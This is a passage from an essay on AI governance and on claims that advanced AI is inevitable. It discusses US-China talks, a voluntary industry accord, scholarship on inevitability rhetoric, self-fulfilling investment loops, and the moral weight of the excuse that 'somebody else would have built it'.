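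Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and wanted to keep it. Amodei also believes that America is ahead, but he thinks it can use the lead to work on safety. A country that is 12 months ahead can delay by six months and still finish first, provided that it has measured the lead correctly and its rival does not speed up. According to KPBS, Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures.

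On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures might later become part of a law.

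The day before the signing, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A company can therefore refuse to release a system even during a race. But OpenAI lost little time, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Talks between the two governments continued that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*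 (2026). Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting chip sales. Neither country has agreed to build less AI or to build it more slowly. If the two countries ever wanted such an agreement, shared tests and a hotline could be a first step toward verifying it.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such checks should extend beyond any single group of countries. It calls for the United Nations to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance, drawing on decades of arms control between states that did not trust each other. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what the chips inside were doing.

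Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The outline includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He has changed his mind about delaying AI since January, but he has not moved towards refusing to build it.

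In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply published on 2 December, Zvi asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to the pause itself or only to the difficulty of enforcing it. Better inspections could address only the second objection. Zvi also thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make the race a weaker objection than Amodei supposes. But he reports that evaluators are not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Rival governments would have at least as much to hide from each other's inspectors.

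## Who says AI is inevitable, and what the claim does

Amodei says that others will build powerful AI whatever his company does. Other developers can read that claim, and if it makes them more certain that everyone else is building, they have more reason to build too. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a claim that AI is inevitable can therefore affect whether it comes true.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. At the end of their study of predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini write that they think if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. In the game between two builders, for example, each should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too, so anything that lowers its confidence below that level can start a race that neither wants.

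### Two camps

Fisher and Severini divide the people who argue about AI's future into transformationalists, who expect it to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and Sam Altman of OpenAI, are certain it will. Altman called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think the change is only likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are not worth making.

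According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree about three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil extends a single curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s. As evidence that innovation might stall, Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep progress steady.

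Sceptics' forecasts can also be wrong. Theodore Modis accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the middle of an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, for endless exponential growth. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it had reached about 92% by the time Fisher and Severini wrote.

They say that certainty about AGI relies more on faith in technology than on science. This is a fair criticism of certainty, but their claim that evidence can't settle the questions is partly out of date. They cite Acemoglu's 2024 argument that systems which learn from people will not outperform people, and AI has since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. Those proofs are much weaker evidence about how long the growth will last.

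### Essays and hearings

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's is about ten times that, but Barkett finds the same four habits in both. Altman and Amodei present themselves as too sensible to make prophecies, but make them anyway. They describe AGI as the next stage of history rather than the result of decisions by companies and investors. They admit risks but promise just as much, and they make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them.

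One of Barkett's main examples is Altman's sentence saying that, after thousands of years of progress, humanity has worked out how to melt sand, turn it into computer chips and end up with AI. The sentence leaves out who paid for the chips and who decided what to run on them. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) also reads it as a claim of historical inevitability that helps to justify huge investments. But Altman introduced it as "one narrow way to look at human history", and Barkett's quotation starts after those words. Amodei's essay is even weaker evidence, because in the passage Barkett quotes, Amodei uses the word "inevitably" while discussing whether people's moral intuitions lead to democracy, not whether AI was bound to arrive.

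Barkett concludes that these companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, although imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Two essays are too few to separate these explanations. Barkett also says the method cannot show whether readers believed any of the essays' claims.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, comes closer to studying an audience by examining six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted passages, mostly about three lines long, by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI promotes American values. The study illustrates these ideas with quotations but does not count how often people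 expressed or rejected them.

It is also hard to tell who influenced whom. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators at the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, so Booker didn't get it from Dally.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as an example of a senator dismissing laws that would slow AI because he believes AI is inevitable. Blumenthal's reason was that companies were in a "gold rush" with hardly any rules, which could equally be a reason to make some. He had not given up on regulation, since in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of advanced models. But he treated a pause as something to predict, even though he could have voted for one as a senator.

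Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. Both claims can be true if AI will be built somewhere whatever Congress does, but American rules affect whether American companies build it. In that case, calling AI inevitable is partly an argument about American companies' market share.

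### Speakers who profit and speakers who are afraid

*Resistance Is Futile*, an essay in the newsletter The Convivial Society, says that stories of inevitability most often come from commercial self-interest. That is a good reason not to take a company's word that AI is inevitable. If an executive would call AI inevitable whether or not it was, the statement isn't evidence either way, and the question has to be settled by other evidence.

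Many people who call AI inevitable would prefer to be wrong. According to the same essay, some are thrilled, while others are resigned or angry. Fisher and Severini's transformationalists disagree about whether AGI will be a blessing or a curse. People who want AI stopped have a motive to say that it can be, so when they say it can't, they are unlikely to be saying so for profit.

This agreement between optimists and pessimists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Fisher and Severini argue that both sides inherited many assumptions from Vinge and Kurzweil. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on expert surveys instead, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys. Many had probably attended because they already took AGI seriously.

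Critics of inevitability can also be wrong about the technology, because even a good analysis of how executives talk doesn't show what their machines can do. Leach, for example, writes that AI models copy rather than learn, which is hard to reconcile with their original proofs of theorems.

### How a belief can make itself true

In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives his example of a bank. Customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they do, even if its finances were sound. A similar process could work for AI:

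1. Investors come to expect that AI will be extremely valuable.
2. They pay for chips, data centres and researchers.
3. Companies use these to train larger models, which can do more.
4. Investors treat the better models as proof that they were right, and pay for the next round.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes much the same loop, and warns that debts and inflated valuations can build up if the expected returns don't arrive in time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that optimistic forecasts attract talent as well as money, and pessimistic ones can slow progress by reducing investment. The chip industry's use of Moore's law as a plan is an older example.

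Unlike a bank run, though, the loop needs the technology to work. Suppose investors will fund a project only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success. Here are three projects that they all believe in:

| | Chance of success with funding | Chance of success without funding |
|---|---|---|
| The belief makes itself true | 80% | 10% |
| The belief is correct anyway | 80% | 75% |
| The belief is mistaken | 20% | 10% |

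If funding raises a project's chance of success from 10% to 80%, investors will usually be right whether they expect success and fund it or expect failure and don't. If the chance is 75% even without their money, investors who expect success are simply correct. A funded success looks the same in both cases, because they differ only in what would have happened without the money. If the chance is only 20% even with funding, most such projects will fail however enthusiastic investors are.

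Google Glass, a small computer worn like glasses, is an example of a mistaken belief that a technology was inevitable. According to The Convivial Society, Phil Libin, who ran the software company Evernote, made a "firm prediction" that in as little as three years he would always wear glasses that added information to what he saw. Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015. Meta has lost more than $60 billion since 2020 in the division that makes its virtual-reality products, without persuading most people to spend time in virtual worlds.

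*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI escapes this kind of failure because it is vague. Its promoters can say that it will certainly come without saying when, so no missed date can prove them wrong and the investment continues. This is a fair objection to promises about AGI, but it poorly describes what language models have already done, some of which can be tested. For example, a computer can check whether a proof is valid, regardless of what investors want.

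One way to tell a self-fulfilling belief in AI's inevitability from a correct one is to look for progress made when few people held that belief. Neither backpropagation nor the image network of 2012 depended on investors who thought AI was inevitable. Another test is whether progress continues when funding falls for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in interest rates. The funding cuts of the 1970s are a poor test because computers were too slow for large networks anyway.

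If a large model performs as scaling laws predicted before the money was spent, the investors' belief had a real basis, although this doesn't show that anyone would have paid for the model without that belief.

The evidence so far suggests that belief in AI had much more effect on when language models arrived than on whether they could work. At 2020 budgets, the largest training runs of 2026 would have been affordable only after decades of falling chip prices. Investors avoided much of that wait by spending more, because they expected a large return. But the extra spending would have achieved little if larger networks hadn't worked better.

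Expectations can also produce resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people organise against a technology because of what they think it will do, and cites the Writers Guild of America's 2023 fight over AI as one example. American film and television writers went on strike that year, partly to limit the use of AI. Language models were still bad at writing films, so the writers were responding largely to a forecast. They won restrictions that made the forecast slightly less likely to come true.

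### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work, because it is hard to stop people from using AI for bad purposes. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

This is probably true of some of what he did. Other people found backpropagation, and a group in Switzerland was training deep networks on graphics cards by 2010. It is less clear who else would have persisted for decades with an unpopular method.

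A person's effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without them. If a company could get the same work from any of fifty applicants, the one it hires has almost no effect. But a replacement often comes later. If other people have a 10% chance each year of making a discovery, they will take ten years on average, so someone who makes it now brings the discovery and its consequences forward by about ten years. That could do serious harm if the world needed those years to prepare.

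A replacement might also build something different. If early designs are hard to change later, an engineer's choice about whether to make a system easy to inspect may affect its successors for decades, even though somebody was bound to build a system of that general kind.

Sometimes a newcomer adds to the competition without replacing anyone. In the game with two builders, the second can truthfully say that the first would have gone ahead anyway, but by joining, it raised the risk of disaster from 40% to 64%.

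The excuse also works badly for groups. If a project has 100 engineers and needs 60 of them, any one engineer can leave without affecting it, and each can truthfully say so. But if 41 leave, the project stops.

A person can be responsible for something that would have happened without them. A man who takes a television from a shop with a broken window is a thief, even if the next person would have taken it instead. People also don't apply the excuse that someone else would have done it to praise. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and hardly anyone thinks a scientist should refuse a prize because somebody else would have made the discovery.

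The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only results mattered, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked each person's special responsibility for their own actions. Someone who agrees with him can still think George should take the job, but can't settle the matter just by pointing to the other chemist.

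Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, rejected inevitability as an excuse. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), he discussed giant computer systems, computer networks and speech recognition, which he feared governments and large corporations would use mainly against people. He argued that anyone who calls such systems inevitable must either believe that society has lost control of technology or hold the "thoroughly immoral position" that somebody else will build them if they don't. He wrote that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide".

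All three technologies arrived, and billions of people now use networks and speech recognition for ordinary purposes. That counts against his fears more than against his view of choice. But he leaves out a third option. A person can conclude from the history of invention that somebody will probably build a thing and still refuse to build it, because predicting that others will do something doesn't justify joining them.

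In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview in MIT's student newspaper, Weizenbaum talked mostly about military work. He said the excuse that something will happen anyway would justify anything, including murder, since people will be murdered whatever any one person does. The comparison is only partly fair. Murder is wrong even if the victim would have died anyway. But building a speech recogniser is wrong, if at all, mainly because of what people do with it, so it matters what would have happened if that person hadn't built it.

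Weizenbaum admitted that he had once ignored such questions. He had helped to design a computer banking system for the Bank of America, and it never occurred to him that he might regret its social effects, because the technical problems were "just too much fun". He thought that if more computer scientists had shared his concerns, progress in computing might have been somewhat slower. By contrast, he said, most American medical researchers would refuse to work on germ warfare. Such refusals affected who made the weapons, but they did not prevent the Soviet Union's secret programme.
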